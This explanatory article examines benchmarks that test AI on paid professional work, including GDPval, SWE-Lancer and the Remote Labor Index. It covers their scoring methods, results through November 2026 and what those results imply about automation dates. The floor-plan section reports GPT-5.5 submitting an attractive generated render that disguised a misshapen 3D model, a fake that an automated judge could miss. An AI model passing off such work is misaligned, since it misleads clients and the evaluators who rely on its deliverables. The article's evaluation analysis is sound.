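# Tests built from paid professional work as evidence about when AI will automate jobs

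## What are these tests, and what could they say about timing?

Since 2025, several companies and research groups have tested AI systems on work that people do for pay, such as freelance design projects, client quotes, financial models and legal memos. Each test is a task suite, a fixed set of work assignments on which researchers score AI systems. The AI produces a deliverable, the finished product a client or employer would receive, such as a report, spreadsheet, video or 3D model. A judge then decides how good it is. The makers wanted evidence about how near AI is to automating work, but readers often want the results to provide a date, which is a stronger claim.

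### From exams to paid work

The best-known early tests of language models were exams. MMLU has about 16,000 questions from dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam contain harder questions written by specialists. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who made a later suite called Agents' Last Exam, object that such tests cover many topics but measure what a model knows rather than what it can do. Exam questions are fully specified and take a person seconds or minutes, and a script can usually check the answers against a key. Paid work is seldom like this. Someone has to open the files, work out which ones matter, keep a long piece of work consistent and deliver something usable. An exam can't show whether a model delivers corrupt or empty files, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues found to be a common failure in *Remote Labor Index* (2025).

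Tests of agents, AI systems that act through software tools over many steps, came closer. In these tests, models repaired bugs in open-source code or navigated websites. Mazeika and colleagues think these tests measure useful skills in isolation but offer little insight into the automation of human labour. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) traces the move from MMLU to SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and then to SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software projects with their real payouts. The company's next suite, GDPval, extended this approach to 44 occupations.

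Timing was part of the purpose of these tests from the start. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes adoption rates and GDP growth as lagging indicators, because electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Testing capability directly could provide evidence sooner, but it doesn't show how long adoption will take to follow.

### How a deliverable becomes a score

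One GDPval task calls for a price quote to a prospective client of a medical-equipment manufacturer. One project in the Remote Labor Index calls for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, made from photographs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes both and classes the tasks in both suites as relatively self-contained. In a self-contained task, the prompt and files supply everything needed, so the worker does not have to find or ask for context, though GDPval does expect some web searching for public facts.

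Other suites make the AI search through files for what it needs. To build APEX-Agents, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days. They then set tasks inside the folders the teams left behind, which hold 166 files on average. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, includes a mock private-equity deal with about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

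A language model cannot do this work alone. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, files, memory and repeated attempts. A published score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

The suites also count success differently. The Remote Labor Index's main figure is the automation rate, the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. The evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

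GDPval's win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which experts judge the AI's deliverable better than, or equal to, the professional's, without knowing which is which. If an AI is exactly as good as the professionals and the graders are unbiased, it wins half of the comparisons that aren't ties. Its win-or-tie rate is then *t* + (1 − *t*)/2, or (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of comparisons that are ties. That is 50 per cent if graders never call a tie and 60 per cent if they call one a fifth of the time.

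A rubric score is the share of a written list of requirements that a deliverable meets. It gives partial credit, so a memo that meets three requirements out of four scores 75 per cent, even if failing the fourth makes it useless. Vidgen and colleagues treat every requirement on their lists as a must-have, so they rank agents by the share of tasks on which the agent meets all of them. The two measures can differ widely. On AA-Briefcase, a suite of multi-week projects from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, the model with the best rubric score failed at least one requirement on nearly every task, as The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports.

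Test makers usually choose tasks for a suite using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks and activities in each. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls it the standard tool for breaking jobs into tasks to track automation. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had a language model label each O\*NET task as digital or not, weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations in which at least 60 per cent of the weighted tasks were digital. They then selected the occupations with the largest total wages in nine sectors of the US economy. Mazeika and colleagues found O\*NET a poorer fit for freelancing, so they used the job categories of Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

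The table compares the main suites that span several kinds of work.

| Suite | Maker | Date | Source of tasks | Number | Average human time | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | September 2025 | Professionals in 44 occupations, from their own work | 1,320 | 7 hours | Experts in the same occupation |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Autumn 2025 | Finished projects, mostly by Upwork freelancers | 240 | 28.9 hours | Three human evaluators |
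| APEX-Agents | Mercor | January 2026 | Bankers, consultants and lawyers, inside simulated projects | 480 | 1.8 hours (estimate) | An AI model with a rubric |
| Agents' Last Exam | UC Berkeley and partners | June 2026 | Projects that experts had already completed | 1,490 (323 still under review) | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis | November 2026 | 14 outside suppliers, in simulated workplaces | 11 fields | Agents get up to 8 hours | Pass/fail or graded checks, depending on the field |

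In the time column, the mean of 28.9 hours for the Remote Labor Index comes from freelancers' own reports. A few very long projects pull it up, and the median is 11.5 hours. Vidgen and colleagues had new experts do a fifth of the APEX-Agents tasks, which took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. The eight hours for GDPx is the limit on the AI's run, not a measure of how long a person would take. *ShellBench* (2026) lists several suites that are not in the table, including AutomationBench, which has 600 business workflows and uses a program to check whether the final records are correct.

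### Four events that "arrival" can mean

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, covering the September 2026 launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, split this into breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without a person directing each action. A suite of paid assignments from many occupations appears to test both, which is why people read the scores as evidence of progress toward AGI. Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggested that GDPval might become for the wider economy what SWE-bench had been for coding. Yiyou Sun, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, said the team built Agents' Last Exam to check predictions that agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and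 2027.

However, these tests match the charter only loosely. Its phrase "economically valuable work" includes nursing a patient and wiring a house, but GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam all leave out physical work. *JobBench* (2026) criticizes suites chosen for economic value for telling "a replacement story", and draws its own 130 tasks from work that people say they would like to hand over.

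Arrival is the date of a particular automation event, so the word means little unless the event is stated. At least four different events are in use.

1. AI matches professionals on isolated tasks. A person still picks the tasks, writes the instructions and uses the result. GDPval bears on this one directly.
2. AI completes most remote projects unaided, from the client's brief to a deliverable that the client accepts. An automation rate above 50 per cent on the Remote Labor Index would be evidence of this, at least for the kinds of project in the index.
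3. AI can fill most remote jobs, including the parts that nobody has written down as a task, and can keep doing so for months among colleagues and clients. No suite in the table measures this.
4. AI has in fact replaced most of that labour. This is a matter of payrolls and invoices, and no capability test can settle it.

These dates could be years apart, so two forecasters who seem to disagree by a decade may have different events in mind. The events also don't have to happen in this order. A company might split a job into pieces, give most of them to AI and cut the staff doing it from five people to one, well before any AI could do the whole job.

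### From a score to a date

Predicting a date from these scores relies on four claims: the score is accurate, the tasks represent the work, doing the tasks means doing the job, and the trend continues. Predicting when AI will match professionals on isolated tasks doesn't require the third claim. Predicting when AI could fill remote jobs requires all four, and predicting when it will actually replace workers also requires a claim about how fast employers will adopt it. If a forecaster gave each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If any of them is false, the true date may be earlier or later than the forecast.

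A test score can be too low or too high. A poor scaffold leads to under-elicitation, where the score understates what the model can do. Brand and Burnham suspect this happened in the first runs on the Remote Labor Index, which gave models one hour per project and little relevant software. The index's makers later improved both the time limit and the software. A careless judge can make a score too high. Human experts are expensive, so some suites use an automated judge, an AI model that grades deliverables in their place. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked 3D render that a judge can catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. An AI judge that cannot use the 3D software well enough to do the job itself will probably miss the fake.

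The tasks may also be a skewed sample, because test makers choose work they can check. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software development, which evaluators could not easily inspect in a web viewer, and search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. Sun and colleagues would reject an assignment to design a role-playing game with monsters but accept one to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. This makes the test cleaner, but much paid work is closer to designing a new game than to copying one.

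Researchers have tried to deal with this on both very large and very small scales. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto 1,016 occupations to see which work the benchmarks cover. At Epoch AI, one staff member had agents attempt tasks from their own job, which makes the test realistic, but only for that job.

The step from tasks to jobs looks like the weakest one for dating the third event. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47 per cent of their time on the core activities that informed the APEX-Agents tasks. They spent the rest on learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. Some of this might disappear if AI did the core work, since people hold meetings partly to coordinate with one another, but people also use some of that time to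 find out what the client wants. Even when a test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models, Brand and Burnham expect people to still delegate and check work, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

Low scores are better evidence that AI cannot yet do a job than high scores are that it can. If the score is accurate, a system that cannot finish the projects cannot do a job made up of them, but a system that can finish them may still fail at the job. Mantas Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that agents could not yet automate people's jobs but that things could look very different in five years. The index supported his claim about current agents far better than his claim about the next five years.

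Patwardhan and colleagues found that the performance of OpenAI's leading models on GDPval rose roughly linearly over time. That trend cannot continue past 100%, and the last tasks models learn to do may be much harder than the first. When scores are near zero, a model can improve a great deal without completing any more projects. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also ask evaluators to compare two AI deliverables for the same project, which can reveal progress even when both fail. They use these comparisons to compute Elo ratings, a method from chess, in which a gap of *D* points means odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1 that the higher-rated system wins.

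A test may also change while its scores are being used to plot a trend. Sun and colleagues plan to rotate tasks in and out of their public set, and SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. The GDPx suppliers are start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, according to the same article. If developers train on similar material, scores could rise faster than AI's ability to do work that no supplier's material covers.

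## What did SWE-Lancer measure?

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the earliest of these suites. In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) took more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork (1,488, according to *SWE-Lancer*, a Ben's Bites newsletter article) and asked how much of the $1 million in real payouts an AI model could have earned. That dollar amount is the benchmark's best-known result. All the jobs came from one client, Expensify, whose expense-tracking app is open source, so anyone can read its code.

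### From a job posting to a grade

The suite has two types of task. In a coding task, the model receives a job posting and a copy of Expensify's code and has to fix the bug or build the feature. In a manager task, the model reads a posting and freelancers' proposals for the job, then picks a proposal. For a feature that inserts images on an iPhone, for example, it has to weigh which clipboard formats each proposal could handle and how many permissions the app would need. The model's pick is marked correct if the engineering manager on the original job chose the same proposal.

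Prices run from $50 for the smallest bug fixes to $32,000 for the largest features. One of the simpler jobs The Decoder describes is about redundant API calls, which are unnecessary requests from an app to a server. A freelancer would have had to find the posting, propose a fix and win the job. The model skips those steps and starts with the title, the description and a ready-made copy of the app. It looks for the code that sends the extra requests, changes it and submits the result. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* documents a version hosted in a UK government collection of AI tests. In that version, the model can also check its work before submitting it, using a "user tool" that rebuilds the app, starts it and operates it in a browser.

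The grader then goes through the same steps in an end-to-end test, in which a script operates the whole app as a user would instead of checking one piece of code in isolation. For a $1,000 bug that made profile pictures differ between pages, the script had to log in, upload pictures and check how they appeared across accounts. Experienced engineers triple-checked these tests. The model earns the full price if the app behaves correctly and nothing otherwise.

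One of the most complex jobs was to add video playback to the web, iPhone, Android and desktop versions of the app. The model has to write far more code for this job, but the process is the same. It gets a description and the code base, and a browser script tests what it submits. A human freelancer would probably deliver a first version, hear what was wrong with it and fix it, whereas the model gets no credit for a player that mostly works. But because the script runs in a web browser, a pass is weak evidence that the video also plays in the iPhone app.

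OpenAI published part of the suite as SWE-Lancer Diamond and kept the rest private. Diamond originally had 237 coding tasks and 265 manager tasks, worth $500,800 in total. This was a third of the suite's tasks but half of its total value. Diamond scores therefore reflect performance on better-paid jobs, which averaged about $1,000 each, compared with about $500 in the private part.

### Dollars earned

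A model's "dollars earned" is the total price of the tasks it passes. The share of tasks solved ignores price, so one model can solve more tasks than another but earn less.

Suppose a client posts ten jobs, nine at $100 each and one at $9,100. A model that does only the $100 jobs has solved 90 per cent of the tasks but earned $900 of the $10,000, or 9 per cent. If it did only the $9,100 job instead, it would have solved 10 per cent of the tasks and earned 91 per cent of the money.

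Clients tend to pay more for work that is harder or matters more to them, so a model scored by money earned can't look good just by fixing trivial bugs. But a few big jobs can swing the result. A $32,000 job counts for as much as 640 jobs at $50, and passing or failing it changes a model's total by 3.2 per cent of the $1 million available.

The dollars are also hypothetical. The total is a rough measure of the human work that the model's correct answers correspond to, at early-2025 prices or older. It leaves out the cost of running the model and paying someone to check its work. More importantly, Expensify set the prices to attract human freelancers. If a model could make the same fix for a dollar, the client would have no reason to go on paying $1,000. So the total is not a forecast of AI companies' revenue or an estimate of the wages that freelancers would lose.

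*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), a follow-up with more than 1,100 freelance-style programming tasks, is further removed from the market than SWE-Lancer because its prices are estimates. Its stated average and total are also hard to reconcile, because 1,100 tasks at an average of $306 come to about $340,000, but the stated total is $1.6 million.

### The results at launch

The best model in February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 26.2 per cent of the coding tasks and agreed with the manager on 44.9 per cent of the manager tasks, The Decoder reported. It earned $208,050 on Diamond and more than $400,000 on the full set. OpenAI's own GPT-4o passed 8.0 per cent of the coding tasks and 37.0 per cent of the manager tasks on Diamond.

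Going by its percentages, Claude solved about 62 coding tasks and 119 manager tasks, or 181 of the 502 in Diamond. That is 36 per cent of the tasks, but it earned 41.5 per cent of the money because the tasks it solved paid slightly more than average. In about two thirds of its successes, it chose between other people's plans, so the claim that an AI "earned" $400,000 as a freelance programmer could mislead people into thinking it wrote all the code.

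Manager tasks are also easier to get right by luck. A random pick from four proposals is correct a quarter of the time, while random edits to a code base will almost never fix a bug. This may be why GPT-4o trailed Claude by only eight points on the manager tasks, although Claude passed three times as many coding tasks. The answer key can also understate a model's ability, because two proposals can both be sound and a model gets no credit for picking the one the manager did not choose.

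On the coding tasks, models often found the right part of the code but did not understand the root cause, so their fixes were incomplete.

These scores come from a single attempt per task, which programmers call pass@1. Under the looser measure pass@*k*, a task counts as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so the score can't fall as *k* grows. Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI’s SWE-Lancer Benchmark*, a summary of the results, notes that extra tools and more reasoning effort also tended to help. Pass@1 is more relevant to automation because a client who receives six different patches still has to work out which one is right, whereas pass@6 relies on the hidden tests to identify it.

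### Later scores and corrections

OpenAI kept reporting results on the coding tasks for about a year, but it changed the data, the unit and the number of tasks. The figures for o3 at high reasoning effort show how much these changes matter. In April 2025, Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI* reported that the model earned $65,250. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed it at $86,000, about a third more.

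In between, OpenAI had revised the dataset so that tasks no longer needed an internet connection while they ran. Miserendino and colleagues describe that connection as a primary source of variability in the scores. The revision probably accounts for much of o3's gain, though OpenAI may also have changed its scaffold. GPT-5, which was new in August, earned $112,000. That was $26,000 more than o3, a lead not much larger than o3's own $21,000 gain since April.

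From November 2025, OpenAI gave percentages instead, without stating whether they were shares of the tasks or of the money.

| Published | Model | Score on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% of tasks |
| April 2025 | o3 | $65,250 |
| August 2025 | o3 | $86,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $112,000 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | 66.3% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 79.9% |
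| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 69.7% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 74.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.4% |

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports results for the new model at a higher reasoning setting than the old one, so part of the jump in November may come from the setting rather than from a better model.

According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the company left out 40 of the 237 coding tasks because they would not run on its infrastructure. If GPT-5.2's score of 74.6 per cent is a share of tasks, it solved about 147 of the remaining 197. Its score on all 237 would have been 62 per cent if it had failed every missing task and 79 per cent if it had passed them all. Even the lower figure is more than double Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ten months earlier. The exact rate of improvement is therefore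 uncertain, but models got much better at these tasks in 2025.

OpenAI's last published SWE-Lancer score appears to be the 81.4 per cent in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). When the company launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it left SWE-Lancer out of its table of coding results and gave no reason. Two plausible reasons are that scores above 80 per cent left less room to measure further improvement, and that a sixth of the public coding tasks had stopped running on OpenAI's own machines.

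Other people can still run the test. The code is in OpenAI's public repository, *Frontier Evals*, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals offer their own version, with three faulty coding tasks removed. They also report a partial rerun of GPT-4o, which is the nearest thing to a replication. The model passed 1 of 19 coding tasks, which is consistent with the original 8.0 per cent, though 19 tasks are too few to tell us much. It got 46 of 100 manager tasks right, compared with 37.0 per cent originally. Sampling error on 100 tasks is about five points, so the difference could be chance, or the subset may have been easier.

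### One client, public code and no conversation

A model may have seen the answers in training, because each freelancer's fix that Expensify accepts becomes part of a public code base that AI developers can copy as training data. The private split only partly protects against this. OpenAI can keep its test scripts secret, but the private tasks come from the same open repository as the public ones. A model could also have seen the answers to manager tasks, since the winning proposal is normally the one whose code ended up in the app.

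In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped using that test because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material had leaked into training data. SWE-bench Verified draws on public repositories, as SWE-Lancer does. That is a reason to trust SWE-Lancer scores from late 2025 less than those from the launch, when the fixes had had less time to enter training data, though it isn't evidence that any particular score is inflated.

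Relying on one client also limits what the scores cover. Expensify's jobs mostly involve work on an app that people use on phones and in browsers. As Analytics Vidhya points out, the suite has little infrastructure work, such as keeping servers and databases running. A model could become very good at fixing Expensify's bugs without being equally good at working on a bank's payment system or a laboratory's analysis code.

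Even within the app, the browser scripts test only behaviour, so a working patch can pass while leaving the code messy and harder for the next programmer to work with. Members of OpenAI's evaluation team told Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter, that they wanted future coding tests to include longer tasks, open-ended design decisions and human review of whether code is easy to maintain.

Finally, the model never talks to the client. Freelancers on Upwork ask what a vague posting means, negotiate the price, warn that a feature will break something else, and revise their work when the client is unhappy. SWE-Lancer leaves out nearly all of this. The manager tasks include a small part of the bidding, but the model acts as the buyer and the proposals are already written. The score could therefore overstate how well a model would do the job, since a model that passes the tests may still work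 badly with a client who keeps changing their mind. It could also understate it, since a model that failed because it misread the posting might have succeeded if it could have asked a question.

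## How much freelance work can AI complete on the Remote Labor Index?

The Remote Labor Index covers far more kinds of work than SWE-Lancer, whose jobs all came from one client, and people rather than scripts judge whether each deliverable is good enough. When the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched the index in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had completed 99 projects (41.3 per cent) and failed 141, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

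### What a project contains

A project consists of a brief, a folder of input files and the deliverable that a professional made from them. Every brief describes the work to do, the material provided and the deliverables expected. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the professionals how long each project took and how much they earned from it.

One brief is for a browser game called Mega Merge, in which players drop objects into a box and combine identical ones into bigger ones. The objects have to fall and bounce realistically, and the screen has to show where the next one will land. The game needs background music and separate sounds for dropping and merging objects. It has to work on phones and computers, and its files must total less than 5 MB. A script could check the file size, but a person has to play the game to judge its quality.

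The projects vary a lot in size. They took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, and cost a median of $200 and a mean of $633. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991, so the most expensive accounts for about 16 per cent of the total cost.

These figures are approximate because the professionals often rounded them. Some prices are estimates of what it would cost to redo the work, not what a client paid. Prices are missing for 5 per cent of the projects and times for 16 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation, so the prices probably understate what the same work would cost now.

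### How evaluators judge a deliverable

The AI agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. At launch, the prompt also told agents not to ask questions. Evaluation begins after the agent submits its files.

1. An evaluator reads the brief and looks through the professional's deliverable to learn what an acceptable result looks like.
2. The evaluator opens the AI's files in a web viewer that can display dozens of formats, including videos, 3D models and CAD (computer-aided design) drawings.
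3. The evaluator compares the two deliverables for up to 20 minutes. On finding a flaw that makes the AI's work unusable, the evaluator stops and fails it.
4. The evaluator gives a score, with written reasons. A 1 means that a reasonable client would reject the work. A 2 means that the client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version. A 3 means that it is also better overall.
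5. Two more evaluators judge the same deliverable independently, and the majority decides.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. At launch, one evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, while the average project took 28.9 hours. Mazeika and colleagues explain that evaluation was quick because the AI deliverables often had glaring errors, and they expect it to take longer as the work improves.

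The researchers first tried rubrics but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design, so evaluators make one overall judgment instead. Evaluators should also forgive a minor omission by the AI if the professional left out something similar and the client still accepted the work.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the judgments at launch were reliable, because agreement is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3 per cent of deliverables without opening them would agree 94.2 per cent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

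Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had passed, which guards against scores that are too high. To look for wrongly rejected work, two of them re-evaluated deliverables from 50 random projects, and they found none. But finding no errors in 50 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8 per cent. At that rate, the best agent would have had about 20 acceptable deliverables instead of 6.

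Evaluators also know which deliverable is the professional's, unlike the graders for GDPval, and their training warns them about typical AI mistakes. This might make them harsher on the AI, so if the launch scores are wrong, they are more likely to be too low than too high. This is less clear for the newest scores, since rechecking 99 passes for a single model takes much more work than rechecking 6.

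### Elo, dollars earned and cost savings

The Elo rating also measures partial progress. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables and judge which is closer to being acceptable and which is better overall. The rating uses the first judgment unless both deliverables are acceptable, in which case it uses the second.

Mazeika and colleagues fix the human professionals' Elo rating at 1,000. At launch, the best agent was Manus, a general-purpose agent from Butterfly Effect, with 509, and the worst was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 411. The 98-point gap means Manus would win about 64 per cent of comparisons with Gemini. The automation rate barely separated them, because Manus had completed six projects and Gemini two. But a rising Elo rating may only mean that unusable work has become less bad. Evaluators also agree less often on these comparisons, 56.9 per cent of the time against 33 per cent by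 chance, although they rarely pick opposite winners.

"Dollars earned" is the total price of the projects that an agent completes, as in SWE-Lancer. Manus earned $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the total, which is about half the share of projects it completed. The projects it completed were therefore cheaper than average, at a mean price of $287. The $22,500 project was worth 13 times as much as everything Manus completed.

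Scale Labs' official leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines "cost savings" as the percentage saved by using the AI, averaged over all projects, with failed projects counted as zero. Mazeika and colleagues use a related measure, autoflation, which is the fall in the total price of all the projects when a buyer picks the cheapest successful option for each one, human or AI.

Autoflation and the average cost saving can differ widely. Suppose a person would charge $100 for one project and $900 for another, and an AI completes the first for $10 but fails the second. The savings are 90 per cent and zero, so the average cost saving is 45 per cent. But the total cost of the two projects falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9 per cent.

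Both measures leave out the cost of failed attempts, which could be substantial. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety let Anthropic's Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, 240 attempts would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable deliverables, at about $950 each. The real cost was lower, because the Center chose a limit that most projects would not reach. But a client who can't tell in advance which projects the AI will get right still has to pay for the failures and for someone to identify them.

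### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate, but it's easy to calculate one by treating the 240 projects as a random sample of similar projects. The table uses Wilson's formula, which works better than a simple "plus or minus" when a rate is close to zero:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of projects completed, *n* is 240, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The project counts are the whole numbers that match the published percentages.

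| Published | System | Automation rate | Projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2–5.3% |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 | 2.3–7.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8–10.1% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5–12.5% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8–21.0% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | 17.1% | 41 | 12.8–22.4% |
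| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 13.6–23.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2–26.4% |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5–26.9% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2–47.6% |

The intervals account for chance in which projects were included in the index and in the results of a single run, but not for systematic mistakes by evaluators or differences between the index and freelance work as a whole.

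Progress was slow at first. The record rose from six projects to ten between the launch and the July update, a difference that could easily be chance. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3 Pro completed only three projects (1.25 per cent), fewer than several older systems, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

The starting date is also a little misleading, because Manus produced nearly all of the deliverables behind its 2.5 per cent score in June 2025, four months before the index came out. This makes little difference, because Anthropic's newer Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects at launch.

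In July 2026, Fable 5 completed 38 projects, nearly four times the previous record. Part of that increase probably came from a better scaffold and larger budgets rather than the model itself. Opus 4.8 completed only 20 projects with the same scaffold, though its dollar budget was smaller because it is cheaper to run.

Many articles, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent. This was the first published figure, and it came from an incomplete run. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains that Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended access for everyone after a US government order on 12 June. According to The Decoder, only 218 of the 240 projects could be evaluated by then. A score of 16.1 per cent on 218 projects is 35 successes. Fable 5's score on all 240 would have been 14.6 per cent if it had failed the 22 missing projects and 23.8 per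 cent if it had completed them.

Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and the Center's results page now lists Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. This matches 38 successes out of 240, so the model seems to have completed three of the remaining 22 projects. The correction is small compared with the width of the interval and does not change the ranking.

The ten projects released as public examples seem to count towards the published scores, although Scale Labs says that official scores use only the 230 private projects. The published percentages fit a total of 240 projects, not 230. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.83 per cent is 2 out of 240, whereas 2 out of 230 would be 0.87 per cent. A model that had seen the public projects in training could gain at most 4.2 percentage points, which would have mattered a great deal in 2025 but can't explain a score of 41 per cent.

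The November results contain the biggest jump so far. Fable 5.1 completed 43 projects, only five more than Fable 5, but Fable 5.2 completed 99. All the models attempt the same projects, so an easy sample cannot explain why one completes twice as many as the next best. A change in the setup might explain part of the difference. Welingelichte Kringen reports that models get up to 24 hours and a budget for each project, but it does not give the size of the budget, and budgets have differed between models before. The 41.3 per cent also comes from a news report of a leaderboard, so it deserves a bit less confidence than the July figures, which the Center published with a description of its methods.

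Even the top of Fable 5.2's interval is below 50 per cent. On this evidence, AI cannot yet complete most projects of this kind unaided, though it is much closer than it was in the summer. The one-project difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to show which is better.

### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

In July, the Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables alongside those of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and a human professional. It judged that none of Fable 5's would be accepted as finished work, and each falls short in a different way.

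In the first project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (roughly rectangular) stone and wants to see it with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. The inputs are a photo of the ring and a table of specifications. The client wants an updated 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring is much better than those of earlier models, and a client who glanced at the picture might well be happy with it. But the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone in place, have a crude rounded shape that a professional would not have delivered. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make an actual ring from the design, and an evaluator who looked only at the images could miss it.

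The second project is an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for Skyline Tree Services. The only input is a recording of the voice-over. The AI has to work out what the speaker is describing, plan matching scenes, draw them in a consistent flat style and time the movement to the words. The finished video should explain how the company cares for trees and make viewers trust it.

Mazeika and colleagues show Gemini 2.5 Pro failing what appears to be the same project in 2025. The newer models produce smoother animation that fits the audio better, but their work is still below a professional standard. A video could have the right length, the right voice-over and a scene for every step, and still look too amateurish for a company to put its name on. Failures like this led Mazeika and colleagues to abandon rubrics.

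The third project is harder because so many files have to agree with one another. The client supplies a scanned cadastral plan (the official drawing of a property), photos of the bathroom and some measurements. The full brief asks for:

- a clean CAD tracing of the plan, to scale
- three designs for the bathroom, each with at least three images, a board of materials and the 3D source files
- six furniture layouts for the apartment, with dimensions in feet and inches although the original plan is metric
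- detailed plans of the lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation for the layout that the designer picks as final

If a wall is in the wrong place in the tracing, the furniture layouts and the lighting plan will be wrong too. A contractor who trusted them could put a socket behind a wardrobe. The newer AI models produce more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's are the best of the three.

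The faked render mentioned earlier also comes from this project. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without textures.

### Which work AI fails and which it completes

To find out why agents failed at launch, Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written reasons from about 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

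| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes its appearance between views |

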